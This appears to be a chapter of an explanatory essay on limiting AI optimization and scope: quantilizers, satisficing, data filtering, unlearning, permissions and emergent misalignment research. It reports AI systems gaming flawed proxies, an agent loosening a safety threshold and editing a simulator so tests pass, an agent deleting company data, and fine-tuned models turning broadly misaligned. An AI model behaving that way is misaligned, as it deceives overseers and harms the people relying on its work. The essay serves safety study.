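A stricter alternative replaces the threshold with a target. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* presents algorithms that make the expected value of some variable equal to a given number. With a target of ten paperclips, a plan expected to produce a million fails, as does one expected to produce none. This prevents overshooting on average, but it puts few limits on how the system reaches the target. A plan with an even chance of producing zero or twenty paperclips also meets the target, and a plan that wrecks the factory might too.

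### How a quantilizer works

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different rule in a paper presented in 2016. Her *quantilizer* needs a proxy objective, a base distribution of ordinary actions and a fraction *q* between 0 and 1. It works as follows:

1. Take the actions that the base distribution could produce, with their probabilities. The distribution might describe what a human worker would do in the same position.
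2. Rank the actions by expected proxy score.
3. Keep the highest-ranked actions that together make up a share *q* of the base probability.
4. Choose one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the design, describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. With *q* = 1, the system imitates the base distribution. As *q* shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximizer restricted to actions the base distribution could produce. Because *q* is a share of probability, splitting one dangerous action into a thousand slightly different versions doesn't make the system more likely to choose one of them, as long as their combined base probability stays the same.

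To see why this limits harm, let *p*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under the base distribution and *P*(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer. The actions that survive step 3 have a total base probability of *q*, so step 4 scales each of them up by 1/*q*. No action can become more likely than that:

P(a) ≤ p(a)/q

Now let *c*(*a*) be any hidden cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives:

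Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a)c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the expected cost of the base distribution. With *q* = 0.1, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most ten times that of the base distribution. The inequality holds even if nobody knows which actions are costly or why.

No other rule with this guarantee achieves a higher expected score. A rule that chose some action more than 1/*q* times as often as the base distribution does would break the bound if that action carried all the cost. To keep the bound for every possible cost, a rule must therefore stay within this limit on every action. Within the limit, it maximizes expected score by giving the highest-scoring actions as much probability as is allowed, which is what a quantilizer does.

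Suppose the base distribution contains 1,000 equally likely actions with proxy scores from 1 to 1,000, and the action that scores 1,000 causes a hidden harm of 10,000.

| Rule | Mean score | Mean hidden cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution (*q* = 1) | 500.5 | 10 | 490.5 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.5 | 750.5 | 20 | 730.5 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | 950.5 | 100 | 850.5 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.01 | 995.5 | 1,000 | −4.5 |
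| Maximizer | 1,000 | 10,000 | −9,000 |

The quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 chooses at random from the top 100 actions, so it picks the bad one 1% of the time and loses 100 on average. This is ten times the base distribution's average loss, the most the bound allows. The quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has almost the same mean score as the maximizer, but its net value is slightly below zero.

Best-of-*n* sampling satisfies the same bound, with *n* in place of 1/*q*. An action can be chosen only if it appears among the *n* drafts, which happens with probability at most *n* times its base probability. In the example, best-of-ten also loses about 100 on average, but its mean score is only about 910, so the quantilizer scores higher with the same guarantee. The guarantee also becomes very weak for large *n*. With the 60,000 drafts that Gao and colleagues used, it allows an expected loss up to 60,000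 times that of the base distribution.

Limiting how much more likely each action can become also avoids the weakness a KL penalty has when errors are heavy-tailed. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 could make a one-in-a-trillion answer at most ten times more likely, rather than ten million times as in the earlier example.

Real base distributions are rarely as even as the one in the table. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a model with three possible answers. Two have a probability of 0.49 each, with true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 0.02 and a true quality of 0.4, but the proxy gives it the top score. A maximizer would always give this worst answer. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 would give the best answer 96% of the time and the worst 4% of the time, for an average quality of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for the base distribution.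 With *q* = 0.02, it would always give the worst answer, just as the maximizer does.

### What the guarantee assumes

How useful the bound is depends on how safe the base distribution is. If people in some job cause a disaster once in a billion decisions, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.001 could cause one in every million. In practice, the base distribution would probably be a model trained to imitate people, since nobody can list everything a careful worker might do. A language model is the obvious candidate, but its training text includes a lot of fiction, so it may produce dramatic acts more often than real people do.

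Costs must also be low on average under the base distribution. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Suppose half of a person's everyday choices eventually do a million units of good and the other half do a million units of harm. The good and harm cancel out for the person, but the expected cost, which counts only the harm, is 500,000. With *q* = 0.1, the bound is five million, so the quantilizer could choose a harmful action every time without exceeding it.

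Quantilization also depends on useful actions not being too rare. If only one in a million human plans would cure a disease, a quantilizer needs a *q* of about one in a million to choose such a plan reliably, and the bound then permits a million times the base distribution's expected cost. Finding one such plan by sampling from the base distribution would also take about a million samples. Arbital raises a similar long-run problem, that a quantilizer would tend to fall short of a good future if such a future is very unlikely given how things stand now.

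Sometimes no value of *q* works. Suppose each of the top 100 actions in the table's example did hidden harm of 10,000. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would do 10,000 in harm every time, and one with *q* = 0.5 would do 2,000 on average, compared with a mean score of 750.5. Even sampling from the base distribution would do 1,000 in harm on average, so doing nothing would be better. A variant of the rule chooses at random among all actions that score within some percentage of the maximum. It avoids mediocre choices, but if one extreme action scores far above the rest, it always picks that action, just as a maximizer would.

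Quantilizers were partly meant to solve the problem of a satisficer building a maximizer. MIRI argues that building a maximizer may be a good way to satisfice but not a good way to quantilize. If the base distribution makes that action very unlikely, the quantilizer will rarely take it, however well the action scores.

This protection depends on what people in the relevant job do, and programmers set up optimizers every day. If 2% of the plans in a programmer's base distribution involve running a powerful optimizer, and these plans score highest, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 will choose one of them 20% of the time. The argument is therefore much weaker for software and AI research than for a job like painting cars.

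### When does quantilizing beat imitation and maximizing?

Taylor's bound treats every error in the proxy as a hidden harm, so it ignores actions that are better than their scores suggest. Carey (2019) shows in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that this omission makes a large difference. Carey splits true performance into an explicit reward, which the system receives, and an implicit reward, which the developer left out. The analysis assumes that the implicit reward averages at least −*k* over human demonstrations, meaning that demonstrators don't often make the mistakes the explicit reward fails to penalize.

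| Range of the implicit reward | Strategy with the best worst case | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited harm, no hidden benefit | Quantilizing | Quantilizer's mean score − *k*/*q* |
| Harm of at most *c*, unlimited benefit | Maximizing or imitating, whichever guarantees more | Top score − *c*, or mean score of the demonstrations − *k* |
| Unlimited harm and unlimited benefit | Imitating | Mean score of the demonstrations − *k* |

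In the example with 1,000 actions, *k* is 10. If the proxy never hides any benefits, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 guarantees 950.5 − 100 = 850.5. Suppose instead that hidden benefits can be very large, but no action hides a cost above 200. All of the top 100 actions could then carry a cost of 200, because benefits elsewhere could keep the average above −10. The quantilizer's guarantee falls to 950.5 − 200 = 750.5, while the maximizer guarantees 1,000 − 200 = 800. If hidden costs have no limit either, enormous benefits among the other actions could offset enormous losses among the top ones, so only a system that reproduces the whole distribution has any guarantee.

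An AI system with wide effects on the world could probably do unlimited harm or unlimited good, and quantilizing guarantees nothing then. A narrow job with a known best result, such as painting one car, fits Taylor's assumption much better. Quantilizing therefore seems to work best where a limit on the system's scope has already ruled out large surprises.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed proxies:

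- In Mountain Car, the proxy rewarded a car for being far to the right, and the maximizer stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish line.
- In Hopper, the proxy rewarded a simulated robot for leaning forward, and the maximizer leaned until it fell over.
- In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game score, and the maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely.

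People supplied 901, 3,835 and 380 demonstrations respectively, and the quantilizers learned by imitating only the top-scoring share *q* of them. The quantilizers beat the maximizers on all three tasks. Only the Hopper quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 did clearly better than a system that imitated every demonstration, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than that system in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. Carey's summary that quantilization outperformed the baselines is therefore correct for the maximizers but mostly incorrect for imitation.

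Video Pinball was also the only one of the three tasks for which the theory offered a guarantee. The mismatch may have arisen because the trained systems learned from a limited number of demonstrations and so only approximated a true quantilizer.

### Setting *q* by the quality of the proxy

*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Gillen, 2023) proposes choosing *q* by measuring how reliable the proxy is on ordinary behaviour. A developer can estimate this reliability with examples held back from training. The system then chooses the distribution over plans with the best guaranteed value, assuming the proxy is at least as reliable as estimated.

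Taylor had already worked out a simple version, in which the proxy's average error over the base distribution is at most *k*. In the example with 1,000 actions, this guarantees the quantilizer a true value of about 1,000.5 − 500*q* − *k*/*q*, which is highest when *q* = √(*k*/500). A more accurate proxy therefore lowers the best *q*, which means the system may optimize harder. An average error of 10 gives a *q* of about 0.14 and a guarantee of 859, while an error of 2.5 gives a *q* of about 0.07 and a guarantee of about 930.

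Gillen replaces the average error with a measure of how much probability a learned model of human values gives to each plan's true value. Under this measure, the best rule is sometimes a quantilizer that excludes the highest-scoring plans, because the estimates of their value are the least reliable.

In practice, provable limits on error tend to be loose. Gillen cites a network that recognizes handwritten digits, for which the provable limit was about 16% and the estimated true error was 1.8%. In the simple version above, overestimating the error ninefold would make *q* three times larger than necessary and so weaken the system. Developers would also be tempted to lower *q*, since each small reduction brings some gain and only slightly more risk. Gillen thinks deriving *q* from theory makes this a little less tempting than setting it by hand.

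Gillen's numerical examples use an artificial distribution of values and an invented limit on the error, and Gillen leaves open how to calculate the rule quickly enough for a language model. Gillen also concedes that a quantilizer might build a maximizer, and suggests penalizing plans that gain the system much more power than expected. A later project, *AISC team report soft optimization Bayes and Goodhart*, found that some agents are very sensitive to their starting assumptions, and that errors in these can greatly change the true result.

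### What researchers have built

The LessWrong forum's reference entry *Quantilization* (last edited December 2024) calls the quantilizer "more of a theoretical tool" than a practical design. That seems too pessimistic for single answers from a chatbot, because a program could draft 1,000 answers, score them and choose at random from the top 100. Finding a trustworthy base distribution would be much harder for a system that takes long series of actions in the world.

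Recent work on language models mostly uses thresholds instead. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) introduced SITAlign, which maximizes one objective, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above set thresholds. At each step, SITAlign estimates how the finished answer would score on every objective for each of the most likely next tokens. It then shifts the probabilities towards tokens that raise the main score and satisfy the thresholds, with a KL penalty on the size of the shift.

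To justify a threshold, the researchers had a 7-billion-parameter model write 20 answers to each prompt and scored them for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the answers that scored −12 or more to be harmless, which suggested that higher scores were unnecessary. With a harmlessness threshold, SITAlign beat the best earlier method for combining objectives by 22.3%, measured by how often GPT-4 rated its answers at least as helpful. With a threshold on humor instead, the improvement was about 10%.

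SITAlign still maximizes helpfulness, so it is not a mild optimizer. Maximizing helpfulness could also make the threshold less reliable. The 90% figure comes from ordinary samples, but a system that searches for the most helpful answer with a harmlessness score above −12 may favor the few harmful answers that pass by mistake. The threshold also applies to the average over possible tokens, so some individual answers can fall below it.

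*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) describes SafeThink, a method that uses a second model to score the safety of a model's partial reasoning. SafeThink keeps this score above a set threshold but doesn't try to maximize it. The researchers chose this design because maximizing safety could make answers too cautious and damage the reasoning. They acknowledge that SafeThink works only as well as the model that scores safety.

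Other researchers have built satisficing into agents that learn by trial and error. Shinriki and colleagues study one that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates. It values each option by multiplying that option's share of past trials by the difference between its average reward and a target.

Suppose the target is a 60% success rate. An option that was used in 80% of the trials and succeeded in 50% of them has a value of 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.6) = −0.08. A second option that was used in the remaining trials and succeeded in 40% of them has a value of 0.2 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.04. The agent therefore tries the second option, which has a lower success rate but less evidence against it. Once an option averages above 60%, its value becomes positive, and the agent tends to stay with it.

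If no option can reach the target, this agent never stops exploring. In simulations, adjusting the target in response to evidence reduced its losses. If the target lies between the best and second-best options, only the best qualifies, so satisficing is the same as maximizing. The rule limits search only when the target is easy to reach, and a developer may not know in advance whether it is. Shinriki and colleagues designed their model to explain goal-directed choice in living things, so they did not test whether it prevents an agent from exploiting a flawed proxy.

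*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes a more safety-focused design. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers it possible to receive a very large negative reward, −*L*. After a long run of high rewards, the agent has a lot to lose, so it avoids unfamiliar schemes that might lead to −*L*. A safe mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls below a fixed threshold.

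Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually performs about as well on average as its best mentor, while asking for guidance less and less often. They also prove that the agent's own policy never triggers an event with a sufficiently simple description before a mentor has triggered it. For example, if "the agent edits its reward record" is simple enough to qualify, the agent won't do it before a mentor does. The guarantee doesn't cover more complicated harms or anything a mentor has already done. The proofs concern an idealized agent that reasons over a vast range of possible environments, so they don't show that anyone could build a practical version.

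*MONA* (2025) limits how far ahead training optimizes. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it, whereas MONA rewards only the immediate step and adds the approval of an overseer who judges whether the step looks sensible for the long term. In the power-grid example, if the coding agent loosened a safety threshold and an edited simulator later let the tests pass, training would not reward the loosening for that later result. The agent still optimizes hard within each step, so it can learn any trick that fits into one step and fools the overseer.

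No leading AI developer appears to use a quantilizer or a satisficing rule to limit how hard a released model optimizes. Developers instead limit optimization during training, mainly through KL penalties and early stopping, without the quantilizer's guarantee for each action.

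## Does restricting tasks and actions make a capable model safe?

Quantilizers and thresholds make a system less likely to choose a harmful plan. A scope limit instead withholds knowledge, tools or permissions, so the system can't carry out a plan that requires them, however hard it searches.

Such a limit can restrict what a model is able to do (its competence) or what it is allowed to do (its permissions). To stop the power-grid agent from editing its simulator, the utility company could have denied it permission to change the simulator's files. It could also have used a model that had never learned how grid simulators work, though such a model might have been worse at maintaining the grid's software.

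Permissions are easy to set and adjust for each job, but they protect only the computers where somebody enforces them. A model that lacks a skill, by contrast, lacks it wherever it runs. This difference matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) for anyone to download and modify.

In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky argues that a system with limited tasks may need only limited powers, and that the aim should be for it never to run a dangerous search. By that standard, permission limits are second best because the system may still look for ways around them.

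### Leaving knowledge out of training

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. Data filtering removes text about a hazardous subject before this training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) on biology that could help someone develop a weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and varied the filtering.

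Their filter has two stages. A program first checks each document against a list of technical terms that the researchers extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, stay in the collection. A small classifier then checks the rest and removes those it rates as hazardous. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. A stricter version has no classifier and removes everything the first stage flags, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

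Measuring what a model doesn't know proved difficult. WMDP-Bio, the usual test of hazardous biology knowledge, has four options per question, so random guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest option scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also used a second format that never shows the model the options side by side, and there the filtered models scored near chance. On tests of unrelated knowledge, the filtered models matched the unfiltered one.

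The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge with further training, using up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining, which typically fail within a few hundred steps. Some of those added safeguards failed even when nobody was trying to undo them. Circuit breaking, for example, quickly stopped working after further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, whereas the filtered models regained none of the missing knowledge. This difference matters in practice because companies routinely train models further on their own documents.

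O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much training in absolute terms. They think obtaining suitable text may be a bigger obstacle than computing power, since creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. Their models were also small and fairly weak even for 2025, and multiple-choice questions measure factual knowledge, which is only part of what dangerous laboratory work requires.

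In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered single tokens of training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. If an article about growing vegetables contains one sentence about disease, a document filter has to keep or discard the whole article, while a token filter hides only the words that carry the medical knowledge.

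The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The largest document-filtered model matched an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams and slightly below the unfiltered model in biology, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size, which is encouraging because the leading models are far larger. But the trend was measured only up to 1.8 billion parameters and may not continue to the size of those models.

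When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered model refused about twice as often as the unfiltered one, and it still answered questions on other subjects. Their result counts against the worry that a filtered model knows too little to recognize dangerous questions and refuse them. They suggest that the model only has to distinguish unfamiliar words from familiar ones. But the filtered model struggled to tell text about neurology from text about infectious disease, so a developer could not easily train it to discuss one and refuse the other.

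Filtering training data seems to work much better on knowledge than on tendencies. Earlier researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because a precise scientific fact appears in only a few documents, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to go along with a harmful request. Data filtering is currently the hardest safeguard to remove from a published model, but researchers don't yet know which kinds of ability it works for.

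### Removing knowledge afterwards

Filtering doesn't help once a model has the unwanted knowledge, unless the developer retrains it from scratch. *Machine unlearning* is meant to suppress the knowledge in the finished model. A leading method, RMU, trains the model so that hazardous text produces scrambled internal activity, while activity on other text stays much the same. Circuit breaking similarly turns the activity from hazardous text at right angles to its original direction, so that later parts of the network can't use it.

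Rathi and Radford compared RMU with filtering by measuring how much further training a model needed to match the medical ability of an unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained on document-filtered data needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model, and one trained with individual tokens removed needed 13 times as many. Before this training, the RMU model predicted medical text much worse than the filtered models, so a developer who tested the models only at that point would have judged RMU the best method, although it was the least durable.

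As models grew, the retraining needed to restore the ability shrank relative to the original training under every method in the comparison. It shrank fastest for RMU, so the advantage of filtering should increase with model size. But filtering may still take proportionally less training to undo in larger models.

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes tests in which unlearning was no more robust than ordinary safety training. The testers concluded that both mainly hide knowledge rather than remove it. Nobody has yet made unlearning reliably durable. It can still make a model safer for ordinary users, but it also prevents some legitimate uses of the same knowledge.

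Teaching a model falsehoods doesn't seem to be an easy way to keep it ignorant of a hazardous subject. O'Brien and colleagues had another model rewrite the hazardous biology documents with errors and added these versions to the training data. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers speculate that the documents still taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

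Filtering and circuit breaking work well together because they fail in different situations. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a model could attempt either from memory or with a passage containing the answer. Filtered models lacked the facts but could still use the passage, so they did well when given it. Adding circuit breaking made the passage harder for them to use. However, no combination withstood every test, and a model that can look up facts may not need to remember them.

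### Controlling tools and permissions

A developer who removes knowledge from a model therefore also has to consider the model's tools. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model adds little danger if a search engine would supply the missing information, because a malicious person could use the search engine directly. The model could add much more danger if its tools gave it access to a private database or control of laboratory equipment.

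The principle of *least privilege*, from computer security, is to give a program only the access it needs for its current job. An assistant that summarizes a customer's messages needs to read one mailbox, but not to send anything or see the company's accounts. A *sandbox* is an isolated environment, such as a copy of a company's files, where an agent's mistakes can't affect anything outside. A time limit ends the agent's access when the job should be over, so it can't keep acting on a forgotten instruction. A human approval requirement makes the agent wait for a person to confirm certain actions before it takes them.

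In July 2025, an AI agent deleted data that a software company depended on. Any of three measures could have prevented the loss. Least privilege would have denied the agent permission to delete the data, a sandbox would have confined the deletion to a copy, and an approval rule would have required a person to approve the command first. None of these measures would have required making the agent less capable or having it optimize less hard.

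Permissions are especially important for agents, because a language model is often more likely to comply with a harmful request as an agent than as a chatbot. They are also useful because they don't depend on the model behaving well. But any kind of safeguard can fail, and participants in one large competition found more than 60,000 ways past the guardrails of 19 AI products.

Developers can list an agent's tools, but not everything a clever agent could do with them, so a permission limit is only as reliable as the developer's knowledge of what the permissions allow. The models that cheated at chess and the forgotten phone in the car-painting example both illustrate this problem.

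Human approval has a different weakness, which is the human effort it requires. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a system that carries out a series of limited orders and can question its user before and during each one. In the discussion below the entry, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objects that such a system needs a person for every medium- or long-term decision, which would soon become impractical. The burden could grow exponentially, because people would need advice from other AI systems to make these decisions, and those systems would need human decisions too.

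Suppose each decision requires advice that depends on three further decisions. Five levels down there are 3⁵ = 243 decisions, for a total of 364 including the original. Christiano would rather have the system predict what its user would say and ask only occasionally. Yudkowsky replies that predicting everything people would object to is much harder than making a burrito with few side effects and reporting any large ones in advance.

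Developers can avoid much of this burden by requiring approval only for irreversible actions. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and ten of them are irreversible, its supervisor has ten requests to read. But it can be difficult to decide in advance which actions need approval. Sending an email, for example, may be trivial or may disclose a trade secret, depending on what it contains.

None of these measures restrains the people in charge. Arbital warns that a powerful system that follows orders is a continuing temptation to its users. This remains true even if every order is narrow and a human approves every action.

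### Can developers set abilities separately?

Developers who limit a model's competence assume that it can be good at one thing and bad at another. Yudkowsky doubts that they can arrange this at will. A general AI system uses the same machinery to think about cars and planes, not a hand-built module for each, so developers can't simply build the two abilities to different levels. He adds that becoming more capable helps with almost any goal, so a system would have reasons to extend its abilities in all sorts of situations, and its developers would need to prevent this in every one.

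An experiment in *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) gives some support to the idea that narrow skills can depend on broader ones. The researchers trained small networks on strings of ones and zeros. In each of four easy tasks, a network had to classify the number of ones in four particular positions as odd or even. The hard task was to do the same for all 16 positions together.

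None of the 40 networks trained only on the hard task learned it within two billion examples. Of another 40 that were also trained on the easy tasks, 27 learned the hard one, usually within 200 million examples. They probably succeeded because they first computed the answer for each group of four and then combined the results. A developer who wanted a network specialised in the hard task would have had to train it on the easy ones as well.

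Michaud and colleagues also tried to make broad networks narrow by pruning them, or deleting the neurons that matter least for the desired skill. In networks trained on two unrelated families of tasks, pruning for one family often left enough of the other that a little retraining partly restored it. The skills were more entangled in some training runs than in others. Extra training to concentrate the desired skill in fewer neurons let the researchers prune more and, in the network they illustrate, robustly removed the other skill.

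The researchers call their task fairly contrived, and note that self-driving cars don't need to train on a library of text. The experiment shows that a narrow skill can require broad training, but not how often this happens in practice. When a job is easy, a developer can use a weaker model instead of restricting a capable one. Many chatbot requests, for example, are for simple facts or summaries, which don't need the most capable system.

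The filtering experiments are stronger evidence against Yudkowsky, at least for factual knowledge. Rathi and Radford lowered medical exam scores nearly to chance while results in most other subjects stayed the same, which is close to setting "cars" and "planes" at different levels. But the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still understand a biology passage when given one, so filtering had removed the facts but not the general ability to understand them.

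The objection therefore seems largely right for abilities such as planning, persuasion and understanding people. A language model can learn these from novels, news, emails and almost everything else people write, so leaving a small set of documents out of its training data would not prevent it from learning them. A system would also need these abilities to get round its permissions.

### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

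Developers often make a specialized model by *fine-tuning* a general one, which means training it further on examples of one task. This can change the model's behavior far outside that task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each followed by code with a security flaw and no comment or explanation. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. Asked unrelated questions, it sometimes praised Nazi ideology, gave harmful advice or asserted that AI should enslave humans.

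The researchers first reported this in early 2025 and call it *emergent misalignment*. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. The choice of questions inflates these numbers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original researchers picked the eight questions after seeing which produced interesting behaviour, and that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

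Narrow training alone did not cause the effect. Betley and colleagues did not see it when they trained models on secure code, or on the same insecure code in response to requests that openly asked for it, such as for teaching. They suspect that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the examples. A company that fine-tunes a model on honest, correct work therefore faces much less risk, although Schreiber and Goldstein cite evidence that even harmless fine-tuning can make harmful responses somewhat more common.

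The risk is greater if the narrow task has a flawed reward. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a simple environment in which models could learn to cheat for reward, and those that did became more misaligned in other situations. Two changes reduced this misalignment. One was training in an environment without the loopholes, and the other was "inoculation prompting", in which the training instructions explicitly allow the cheating so that the model doesn't learn to disobey instructions by cheating. Strongly optimizing a faulty proxy, even on a narrow task, can therefore do damage outside the task as well as inside it.

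Researchers disagree about how common emergent misalignment is. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models showed the effect in both runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. One of them was DeepSeek-V3.1, whose two copies were each given a sentence to complete about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust. The copy trained on secure code wrote that it would "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

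In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the problem. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, and left out questions about the training topic. Their score is the increase in bad behaviour as a share of the largest increase possible. If deceptive answers rise from 20% to 60%, the score is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

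| Model | Average score over all datasets |
|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

The two newest models, at the bottom of the table, did best, and size made no clear difference. This may not conflict with the results of Schreiber and Goldstein, who worked mainly with insecure code. Domingues and colleagues also found that insecure code produced almost no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, while several other datasets did produce them. They tested no model with more than 70 billion parameters.

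The low scores of the newest models are only partly reassuring. Gemma-4-31B still scored 0.425 for deception. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and the fine-tuning method left an important part of most of its layers unchanged, so other methods might affect it more. Ministral-3-14B scored high, but fine-tuning also made it less capable, so some of its apparent misalignment may be plain error.

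The effect also has limits. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that misaligned answers are most common for prompts that the original model represents similarly to the training examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it sensitive to small details of the data. The length of the answers mostly explained why a handful of good examples seemed to cure the models almost at once.

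There is no agreed explanation. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarizes one account, in which becoming generally bad is a more stable solution for the network than becoming bad at only one task, and fits the training examples better. If this is right, it would be hard to confine a change to one domain.

Schreiber and Goldstein propose early stopping as a remedy. In five of the seven runs that showed the effect, they could stop training before any detectable misalignment appeared and keep at least 90% of the new coding skill. The average share kept over all seven runs was 93%. For GPT-4o, whose intermediate versions they could not inspect, using smaller training steps removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept almost 98% of the skill.

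Betley and colleagues doubted that early stopping would be enough, because in their runs on a 32-billion-parameter model, coding skill kept improving after misalignment appeared. The newer results are good evidence that stopping early gives up little skill in most runs. But "no detectable misalignment" means no statistically significant difference from the model trained on secure code, so there could still be a small effect. Domingues and colleagues also warn that some remedies only hide emergent misalignment from the standard tests. If early stopping works, it would be an example of limiting how hard training optimizes to keep a scope limit from backfiring.

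All of this concerns general models trained for one job. A program that can only output protein structures has no views on human slavery that training could corrupt. Fine-tuning a chatbot to write code doesn't make it that narrow, because it keeps its other abilities.

### Danger inside the permitted domain

Even a narrow system can do great harm within its own field. A model that designs vaccines needs to know how viruses spread and evade the immune system, and the same knowledge could help someone make a virus more dangerous. A filter strict enough to remove the danger would also make the model much less useful.

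Mateusz's 2025 essay *Bounded AI might be viable* calls a domain *high-risk* if the abilities that bring great benefits are hard to separate from those that could cause unacceptable damage. Examples include medical research, self-driving cars and software for life-critical systems. The essay argues that these domains are common and that their benefits tempt developers to be too optimistic about safety.

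It proposes *Bounded AI*, meaning systems that are strong in the abilities a job needs and weak in those that would make them dangerous in combination. Mateusz pictures every possible mix of abilities as a point in a space with many dimensions. Some mixes are too weak to deliver the benefits people expect from superintelligence, and others are strong enough to cause a catastrophe that nobody could stop. The essay conjectures that between them lies a "Goldilocks zone" of systems that are useful and still safe, and it gives several examples of what such a system might look like.

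| System | Abilities it needs | Abilities it must lack | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory assistant that finds and tests drugs | Reading research, searching for molecules, designing experiments | Persuasion, understanding of social dynamics, the computer skills to copy itself elsewhere | Independent approval of each experiment |
| Software engineer | Writing and testing programs | Improving or copying itself, deliberately adding security flaws | Extensive tests, with formal proofs for high-risk uses |
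| Surgeon that guides a robot | Planning operations within set constraints | Understanding its simulator well enough to exploit it | Simulation of each movement, and a human surgeon for uncertain cases |

The laboratory assistant is the most convincing of these. A model can learn a lot of chemistry without much text about politics or human psychology, and filtering has worked for subjects that are harder to separate than that. The software engineer is much less plausible. A programmer has to understand security flaws to avoid them, and anyone who understands them well can also add them. Software engineering is therefore a high-risk domain by the essay's own definition, and its safety has to come from permissions and checks on the finished code rather than from gaps in the model's competence.

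The laboratory assistant also needs a limit on how hard it optimizes. Mateusz worries that searching too hard could turn up a drug that scores well but proves disastrous, which would be a Goodhart failure within the permitted task. The suggested remedy is to favor drugs similar to ones people have already tested, much as a quantilizer relies on a trusted base distribution.

Mateusz also requires that people be able to interrupt the system, because nobody can be certain exactly which abilities it has. A developer should ask how large the system's effects could be and how easily someone could stop them, both inside and outside its domain. The less certain the developer is about one answer, the stronger the other has to be. This approach assumes that people will notice harmful effects before they become unacceptable and that they understand the domain well enough to recognize them. The essay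 therefore excludes automated AI safety research as a whole, though it would allow subtasks that people can check.

The essay discusses, not entirely seriously, a proposal that combines both kinds of scope limit. Developers would translate a scientific library into Sumerian and train a powerful model only on that. A weaker model would translate its answers into English, but only if they were about medical research. The powerful model could not talk to most people even if it escaped, and any Sumerian appearing online outside discussions of ancient history would be a warning sign.

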